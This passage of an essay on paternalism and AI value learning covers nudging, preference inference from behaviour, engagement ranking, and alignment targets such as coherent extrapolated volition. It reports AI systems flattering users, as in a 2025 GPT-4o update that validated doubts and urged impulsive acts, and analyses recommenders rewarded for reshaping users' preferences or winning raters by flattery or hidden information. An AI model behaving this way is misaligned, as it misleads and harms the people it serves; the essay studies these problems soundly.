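Whether others may correct a person's mistake is a separate question. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended steering people without forbidding anything, for instance by placing fruit at the front of a cafeteria or enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. The aim was to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein later distinguished several situations in which officials might apply this test. Sometimes people already know what they want and need help getting it, like a driver using a navigation device. Others acknowledge a self-control problem, like the smartphone users who paid for limits. The test gives a clear answer in both situations. But sometimes people would be content with whatever they were steered towards, or would come to prefer it because they had been steered. Joe may be glad of the fruit on fruit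 days and of the cake on cake days. Sunstein concedes that more than one arrangement then passes the test, which gives no way to choose between them.

Sugden thinks that Joe's situation is common and that acknowledged problems of self-control are rarer than advocates of nudging suppose. Someone who says she ought to eat less cake has not asked a cafeteria manager to influence what she eats. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes that economists stop trying to work out what people would want if they made no errors. He argues that each person has an interest in having more opportunity to get whatever she might turn out to want, whether or not her wants are consistent. Norah should be free to order the apple on Monday and to change her mind a week later. She can regard both choices as her own, and no expert has to decide which one reflects her true preferences.

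This rule has appeal for people who do not trust one another's judgement. It does not depend on a theory of welfare, so it would protect the watch buyer's purchase even if the watch did her no good. But it gives a cafeteria no basis for choosing which food to put at the front, because customers have the same opportunities whichever food goes there. The rule is also hard to apply to people who want fewer temptations. The app that limited phone use gave its users an additional option, so Sugden could presumably welcome it. Yet they used that option to make other things harder to reach, which would be strange to pay for if more opportunity were always in a person's interest.

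Ferreira suggests a compromise in which officials nudge only the people who do not confirm their own behaviour. Smokers, for example, would get reminders only if they wanted to quit. Officials could instead help people think about their past choices and let them draw their own conclusions. Both ideas require asking people what they want, but in practice those who restrict other people's choices may not rely on the answer.

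Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied such restrictions in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021). Some participants decided which options others could choose from, with smaller payments sooner or larger ones later. They often removed the impatient options, believing that this helped, although they could have given advice instead. They did so even when none of the payments was immediate, so the temptation of immediate cash could not have been the reason.

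In the laboratory, people restricted others' choices as if to bring them into line with what they themselves aspired to choose, rather than to protect others from the options they found hard to resist. Those who restricted more were also more likely to support real paternalistic policies.

They sincerely believed they were helping, but that belief came from their own ideals rather than from knowledge of the other person. The friend who hides the watch buyer's credit card may be just as sincere in thinking the buyer will thank her one day. If the friend would be ashamed to want such a watch herself, she has a reason to check whether the buyer would be ashamed too.

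## What an AI system can learn from behaviour

The friend who hides the credit card knows the watch buyer and can ask what she thinks. The company behind a video app has probably never spoken to its users, but it has a record of what they watched and when they stopped. Developers usually start from records like these in *value learning*, which means having an AI system infer what people want or value so that it can act accordingly.

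### Clicks and ratings

Social media companies rank posts by predicting how each user will respond to them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

Chatbot developers rely more on ratings. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) describe the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* People compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these picks, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that a pick does not show why someone made it or how much they cared, and that the method treats a passing taste the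 same as a deep moral conviction.

Both methods use actual preferences as the standard unless developers add something. If a man watches one more video, the ranking system will show him more like it, whether or not he is glad the next morning that he watched it. It is hard to say what developers should add, because his behaviour does not even establish what he wants now.

### A man who watches until two

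Suppose a man watches videos until two every night and gets up tired at seven. He may value the videos more than sleep and be choosing well. He may want to sleep but lack the willpower to stop. Or he may hate videos and always do the opposite of what would serve his goals.

The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching him would rule it out. They split any account of a person into two parts. The *reward function* gives a number to each action he could take in each situation, according to how much he values it. The *planner* turns those values into behaviour, and includes both his good sense and his biases. An account fits if its planner, applied to its reward function, produces exactly what he does. Any reward function can be part of an account that fits,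 because it can be paired with a planner that produces his behaviour whatever the values are.

| Account of the man at midnight | Value of another video | Value of going to bed | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loves videos | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value |
| He acts against his goals | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value |
| He has no goals | 0 | 0 | Watches, whatever the values are |
| He is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher value, except late at night with a video in front of him |

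More data about a person's behaviour would not settle what he wants. Suppose a man installs an app in the afternoon that will lock his phone at eleven, and then switches it off at midnight. He may want to sleep, as most people would conclude, or he may value both setting the lock in the afternoon and switching it off at night, each for its own sake, in which case he is getting exactly what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and different accounts of what the person wants still fit.

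When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The first three accounts in the table need programs barely longer than that. The first can be written by taking the program for his behaviour and adding a line that gives a value of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. The second needs only a couple of minus signs as well.

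The same trick works on the weak-willed account. If we reverse all its values, so that he hates sleep, and reverse the planner, so that it seeks low values instead of high ones, the new account fits his behaviour equally well and is about as simple.

The weak-willed account probably takes a longer program than the first three, because it has to specify when his will fails and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this, since nobody has a precise definition of a sensible account. If they are right, choosing the simplest account favours the wrong ones. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who wants sleep from one who hates it.

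An assistant that adopted the first account would queue more videos, while one that adopted the fourth might dim the screen at eleven. This is as much a problem for actualists as for idealisers, because the accounts differ on what he wants now, before any reflection.

### Assumptions about mistakes

People can often tell whether a friend who stays up late is weak-willed or happy being a night owl. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what mistakes they make, and that a machine would need some too. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine cannot learn them from observation alone.

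A common assumption, *noisy rationality*, is that people tend to pick what they value most but make random slips, which are rarer when more is at stake. In the standard version, the chance of picking an option is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its value. Suppose the man stays up on 27 nights out of 30. The odds are nine to one, and *e* to the power of 2.2 is about nine, so the system infers that staying up is worth about 2.2 more to him than going to bed. If he is weak-willed, his slips aren't random, and each late night strengthens the system's mistaken inference that he values staying up more.

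Other researchers assume particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who modelled people as planning too few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. In such a model, locking the phone would count as evidence of weak will, because a man who simply loved videos would have no reason to do it. A later approach is to assume that people are close to noisily rational and learn from the data how they depart from noisy rationality.

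An AI system could also trust some kinds of behaviour more than others. *What is ambitious value learning?* is a post about inferring people's values from everything they do. In the discussion under it, one commenter in effect proposed trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go and treating the rest of their behaviour as possibly mistaken, but admitted that this proposal was almost certainly wrong.

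Each of these assumptions could be wrong about a particular person. Like the rules economists use for discarding suspect choices, they need support from something other than the choices themselves.

### An impulsive self and a reflective one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform could harm its users even if its owners cared only about making them happy. In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each user, and only the reflective self's benefit counts. It works as follows:

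1. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self while it is still interested. Watching it costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
2. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. On average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.
3. There is a probability *p* that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. So after the reflective self has had enough, the user watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings no benefit.

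The average length of a session is therefore 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*), and the average benefit is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8 (these numbers are invented). The reflective self then wants five items. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its items harder to resist.

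| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off by 4, so he stays away. The owners would see his sessions get longer and longer until he suddenly quit.

The owners could also have reached nine items by holding the reflective self's interest for longer. If *p* were 0 and *q* rose to 8/9, the user would watch nine items and the benefit would be 9 instead of 1. The owners could not tell from his behaviour during the session which of the two had happened.

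Temptation isn't always harmful in the model, since items that are harder to resist may also be better. If *v* rose to 2.4 as *p* rose to 0.5, the benefit would go up from 5 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl that guests have emptied. Refilling it is probably kind if it held salad, but if it held crisps, the guests may be hoping that nobody will.

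The model shows that high engagement doesn't always mean high benefit, but it doesn't show how often the two differ. It also assumes that the reflective self is the right judge of what benefits the man. Heathwood would give weight to the impulsive self's wants if the videos really appealed to him, in which case the late-night part of the session might do him some good.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

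Milli and colleagues looked for a gap of this kind on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

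The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked tweets and the most recent ones in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary. A difference of 0.06 standard deviations is very small.

| | Engagement-ranked compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
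| The author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| The reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| The reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| The author was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. Yet users barely preferred the tweets it selected overall, and they liked the political tweets it selected less than the most recent political tweets. This is decent evidence that the ranking gave people political material they did not want, but the slight overall preference hardly supports the claim that it gave them tweets they didn't want in general.

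Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked tweets. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Users may well want to read insults aimed at their opponents and say so when asked. Answers given in a few seconds are still actual preferences, and some users might be embarrassed by theirs if they thought about them.

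The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank. With a larger pool, participants might have chosen some civil tweets from the other political side.

### An update that test users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is the usual word for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

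OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

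Ratings also affected the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

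The thumbs-up data accurately recorded people's reactions soon after they read an answer, usually before they had acted on it. Someone who liked being told to resign immediately might feel differently a month later.

### Whether people prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would choose flattery. They had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

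In another of their studies, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots every other day for three weeks or used no chatbot. Afterwards, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. Someone who learned this might give up the flattering chatbot, or decide that feeling understood was worth the small loss of satisfaction.

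Flattery can also make it harder for people to reflect on whether they want it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People with a flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality than people with a non-flattering one rated theirs. They were also surer they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. If a researcher had then asked whether they stood by their preference for that chatbot, the flattery would have influenced their answer.

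But people do not want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as investing or giving money away, then had them decide. The study's ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their first leaning on average, probably because it also gave them useful information. People found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

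The two results are compatible. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister may want sympathy, while someone dividing her savings between two funds mostly wants to get it right. Conlon and Schwardmann also started from a fairly flattering chatbot, so their users may already have had as much flattery as they wanted.

Whether ratings teach a chatbot to flatter also depends a good deal on who gives them and what they think they are judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but often the user's claim deserved agreement. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in a collection of votes from users of a public website. In a collection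 designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries, it was −2.3, meaning that raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

### When the system changes what people want

People's preferences change, and a system that learns from them can also influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommendation system shows him one, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one +100. Suppose developers train the system to maximise the total of the ratings Bob gives as he sees each item. The total returns to zero after the second conspiracy theory and is positive from the third, so the best policy by this measure is to convert him.

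The obvious remedy, serving the preferences Bob had at the start, seems right only if he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them. The system would then leave him alone. If he already was one, it would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Weakness |
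|---|---|
| Those Bob has at each moment | It pays to make him easier to please |
| Those he ends up with | It pays even more, since his earlier objections no longer count |
| Those he starts with | The system may stop him from changing his mind |
| Those he would have had without the system | The system can't help him improve on these, and may still influence him badly |
| Those he has at each moment, provided that the system does not affect how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
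| His next reaction only | Clickbait still pays, because the system ignores the trust it will cost later |
| One set that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick it |
| All the sets he might come to have, acting only if none of them rates the result worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies, as it does for Bob |

Carroll and colleagues think many recommendation systems roughly follow the first rule. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on ratings to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that wins them over by flattery or hiding information can score well. Both comparisons are approximate, and the example of Bob is a simplified illustration of what such a rule would reward. It is not evidence that any company's system has converted anyone.

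Making someone easier to please counts as an improvement under the first rule, as it does under Bykvist's way of comparing lives by how strongly a person would favour each while living it. Anyone who dislikes Forrester's desire machine has a similar reason to dislike what happens to Bob.

Yet we can't tell from the ratings alone that anything has gone wrong. Suppose the system recommended statistics lectures instead, which Bob dreaded at first and came to love. The ratings could be the same, and most people would be glad the system had persisted. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own examples, and suspect there may be no general answer to which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do so.

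### A change of mind or noise

Even when nobody is trying to influence them, people give different answers to the same question at different times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*, AAAI 2026). The descriptions covered eight features, including the patients' child dependents, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases came up twice in every session.

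When people were given the same case more than once, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the case. They did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Models trained on people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent ones.

Some of the changes followed a pattern. As the sessions went on, many people relied on fewer features and gave more weight to the one they thought most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later choices. But they may instead have been tired and stopped reading the rest of the description, which would make their earlier choices a better guide.

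Keswani and colleagues could not tell which was true of any particular person, even with hundreds of choices from some of them. Someone who switches from one patient to the other may have decided it is wrong to hold a man's drinking against him, or may not have noticed the line about drinking this time. Both lead to the same choice, so the researchers think systems will also need to learn people's reasons.

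## Reflective endorsement as the target for AI systems

Even an AI system that knew all of a person's reasons would need a rule for handling those she would not endorse on reflection. Suppose the watch buyer tells an AI assistant to order the watch. Its developers might have given it any of six targets, and each could lead it to do something different in her case.

| What the assistant serves | What it might do |
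|---|---|
| Her instructions | Order exactly what she typed, even if she got the model number wrong |
| Her intentions | Notice the mistake and order the watch she meant |
| Her revealed preferences | Order it and show her three more, because she keeps looking at them |
| Her informed preferences | Work out whether she would still want it if she knew that luxury goods don't win people friends |
| Her interests | Remind her that the roof needs fixing first |
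| Values | Consider everyone affected, including Marcus, who will mind being outranked |

The last row is the vaguest. The philosopher Iason Gabriel defined values as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that developers can do little with this definition. They also explain why developers might not want to align systems only with users' intentions. A political party might ask for help winning votes, and a system that faithfully served this intention could, under competitive pressure, produce campaigns so persuasive that they damaged public debate.

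Developers who want the assistant to serve endorsed preferences are choosing a version of the fourth row. They then have to decide what to assume the buyer has learned, and who works out what she would want after learning it.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) considered what goal programmers should give a machine so much more intelligent than people that it could reshape the world. He thought the programmers had neither the wisdom nor the right to choose a goal for everybody, and that they should have the machine work out what humanity would want and do that.

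His starting example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but Yudkowsky says that his *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The machine would *extrapolate* everyone's volition by predicting what they would want after four changes:

1. *They know more.* Fred learns which box has the diamond.
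2. *They think faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks gets an extra week to think, and sees a simpler way.
3. *They are more the people they wish they were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded he would be horrified by the plan, so the machine would not count it as his volition.
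4. *They have "grown up farther together".* People change one another's minds, so the machine should not predict what each of them would become alone in a padded cell.

The first two changes resemble the full information that idealisers ask for, and the third gives weight to second-order desires. Under the fourth, people would reflect together, unlike Carlsmith's solitary ghost.

The machine would act only where people's extrapolated volitions agree, which is what "coherent" means. Three things would weaken a volition. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with it at a short distance, need a long education first at a medium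 one, and find it incomprehensible at a long one.

A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might block a mild, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to be quicker to prevent things than to bring them about. If people's very distant future selves would probably love cheesecake, for reasons nobody can follow now, that may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

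This is a sensible response to the worry that an ideal adviser might be too unlike the person it advises, because that difference would count against its positive recommendations. But a veto can also change people's lives a great deal. Yudkowsky's list of ordinary practices that people might one day regard as crimes includes sending children to school. If a veto needs little support even when the adviser is very unlike the people it advises, the AI might close the schools for reasons that no living parent understood.

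The procedure also applies to itself. Before counting one of Fred's desires, the machine would check whether he wants it to count, and it could replace the procedure if people would prefer another. Rosati's two-tier internalism similarly lets people decide which kind of reflection has authority over them. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards, so the programmers' initial choice of procedure might still matter.

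He would not let people treat one another like this. If Fred tells a friend that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend should let Fred decide, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. He thinks a machine that can grant any wish is different. He sees little moral difference between the machine shooting Fred and it merely warning him that his wish is dangerous before granting it.

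### Second thoughts

Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in its own text. Within two days of writing it, he had decided that some of his rules about agreement belonged to a world that people might choose to live in permanently, whereas he wanted only a first step that would find out what people wanted and then be replaced by it. He added that he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky still recommended coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for AI systems, but he became much more cautious about it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that he helped to write, presents it as a goal only for developers who are extremely confident that they can make a machine pursue something so complicated. It recommends limited tasks for their first very advanced system and suggests that this goal might suit their second.

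On the later account, if nearly everyone's extrapolated volition were not to be turned into paperclips, but people's volitions differed about pizza toppings, the machine should protect people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone. It could also help someone whose own preferences are inconsistent. Some students in Benjamin's experiment had circular preferences. If someone had such preferences among three toppings, the machine could see which he picks when offered all three, find out which he enjoys most, or let him choose and make sure that none of the pizza is poisoned.

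Only people now alive would have their volitions extrapolated. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out animals. One is that if people would come to care about animals on reflection, people's extrapolated volitions would protect animals anyway. Another is that an animal's extrapolated volition might be very strange, as in the example of the dog with the enlarged mind. A commenter on the page doubted that giving every living person equal weight was the obvious choice, since someone rich might want to weight people by their present influence, and equal weights would take power from many of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project would need.

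Cruel wishes that survive reflection are a harder problem. Suppose that 90% of people would still want to own artificial people as slaves after any reasonable kind of reflection. Arbital suggests that the machine also extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and use it to approve or reject the result. If the result was rejected, the machine would start again, leaving out any part of people's volitions that would disregard everyone else if it had the power. If the second result was rejected too, the machine would shut down. The defence of this exclusion is that someone who thinks it is fine to disregard others cannot complain about being disregarded. But the exclusion gives up on serving whatever people would endorse, as Harsanyi did when he excluded malice.

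In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one way of combining people's volitions, in which people bargain with one another and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 99% of people would create a heaven, worth +1 to each of them, while 1% sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each person in it. Without a deal, someone in the majority can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The majority would do slightly better to give the minority all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create a hell, which would leave the majority with 0. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should bargain from that starting point, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to carry out his own proposal.

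### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues object that the proposal treats people as black boxes and leaves it unclear how a machine would work out what they would want. They would rather ask people about their values and publish the answers in a form anyone can inspect. They define a value more narrowly than Gabriel did, as a set of things that someone attends to when choosing, and not merely as means to something else. A man picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check expresses a value.

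They tried this with 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and politics:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what the answer should take into account. If she offered a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked what good thing the rule protected, or when she had lived by it herself. It then wrote up her value on a card, which she could edit.
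3. She read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one participant's value to another's, and said whether that person had become wiser.
4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network a *moral graph*.

They used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values, because it counts indirect support. If some people judge value A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score.

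The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. About 89% of participants thought their value had a fair place in it. The researchers also had two similar groups use Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. The moral graph participants rated their process higher than the Pol.is groups rated theirs on every question about how well it represented them and how much they trusted it.

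Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the method would find expertise without anyone choosing the experts. In 60 of the interviews, the participant said she had had or considered an abortion, and the value these women expressed most often was "informed autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. That result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and the value came up in only about 13 of the 60 interviews.

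The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by reversing the change in some of the stories and seeing how many people still call it progress. People may also agree that a character has become wiser without adopting the character's new value.

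Still, the moral graph avoids one difficulty with Yudkowsky's proposal. Ordinary people can judge every step in it today, so nobody has to trust a prediction about what they would think after changing beyond recognition. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that people could one day also check further steps proposed by a much more intelligent system.

### Reflecting with a machine, and again two days later

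The moral graph is meant to guide one system for everybody, whereas *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) aims for a separate standard for each user. The researchers asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to judge whether a computer character was behaving respectfully as it picked apples on a small grid shared with three others. Each participant explained a few verdicts. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others to consider, and asked for a response. It then used the whole conversation to predict that person's verdicts on new examples. Nine other people did the same for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

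The table compares the accuracy of the system's predictions with those of a similar one that left out the reflective part of the dialogue. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Car dilemmas (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

These scores are modest. A simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own car verdicts reached 79%, although the dialogue needed only six examples. The case for individual standards was stronger for respect than for cars. Participants used 12 features between them to judge respect, and only two participants used the same set. A network trained on everyone's verdicts did no better than guessing.

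In interviews afterwards, several participants said the system's suggestions had made them rethink what respect meant. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection. But participants judged the test examples after the dialogue, so the system may have scored better partly because it had influenced the verdicts it was predicting. To find out, the researchers would also need to collect verdicts before the dialogue.

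People may also need time after receiving advice before they can say whether they endorse it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people spend two weeks using a browser extension that prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel. If they later opened an email on the same topic that shared many of the same words, the extension prompted them to rate the conversation again. The researchers collected both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

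| | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only just (*p* = .045). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy a chatbot had described, and one of them replied that the policy was no longer in force. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and decided that the chatbot had been more accurate than he first thought.

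This is thin evidence. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic doesn't show that anyone had acted on the advice. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice with nothing in between, and being asked repeatedly may itself make people more critical. One participant said the surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. But the method could pick up second thoughts that people have only after they would have clicked a thumbs-up button.

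### When the question changes the answer

Some people in both studies changed their minds partly because a system had asked them to think again. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that preferences normally work this way. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, and they may favour different options depending on whether they choose, rate or price them. If asking someone what she wants helps to form her preference, an AI system that asks is not simply measuring a preference she already had.

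They conclude that developers should stop looking for preferences that the system hasn't influenced, and should limit how the system changes people. They propose five limits. The system should not set a person's short-term wants against her long-term values. She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, and it should not add to her factual errors. When her preferences are unclear, it should keep her options open.

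The second limit is reflective endorsement, which Kanwal and Tran judge by the preferences the person has at the end. By itself, this limit would allow a system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The third limit is supposed to prevent that. At each moment, they compare the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system with those expected under some baseline, such as minimal interference. They cap both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps.

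Suppose a man's taste for long articles is 6 out of 10 and would stay there without the system. A feed of short videos lowers it to 5, then 4, then 3 over three months. These scores differ from 6 by 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so a cap of 5 on the sum would rule out the feed. The cap would also rule out a reading course that raised his taste to 7, then 8, then 9.

For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. That would allow the reading course, but somebody has to decide that the course is education and the feed is not. They acknowledge that such decisions are moral, and that limiting influence can be wrong when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. For example, if a system had to keep Asha's preferences close to what they would have been without it, she would go on eating last. Kanwal and Tran have not tested the limits, and they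 do not say how to measure most of the quantities involved.

An AI that guides a user's reflection can steer it without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention, which features to suggest or which story to tell. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that after a long dialogue it is hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted. This would be even harder if the system flattered her.

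Friends also steer one another, and nobody thinks people should therefore make decisions alone. But friends disagree with each other, whereas one company's system could push millions of people in the same direction. Developers could at least have a second system argue the other way. If the watch buyer reached the same view of her purchase whichever system she talked to, steering would be a less likely explanation for that view.

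### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for any system with a broad role in people's lives. They accept learning preferences for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how they would trade cost against quality. They call informed preferences a "partial solution" that can handle changes of mind that come from learning or thinking harder. It cannot handle cases where a person takes up a new way of life, such as an artist who becomes a banker, or adapts to an oppressive one, because the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

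They think an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role. A general assistant should do what a good assistant does, and everyone with a stake should help negotiate what that is. Current training already partly works this way. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how well each answer follows the instructions, which is a standard for a kind of task rather than a report of everything the raters want.

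This makes the watch buyer's case much easier. A good shopping assistant would find her a fair price without asking about her colleagues, a good financial adviser would mention the roof, and a good therapist might well ask who she hopes will notice the watch. None of them would have to work out what an ideal version of her would want.

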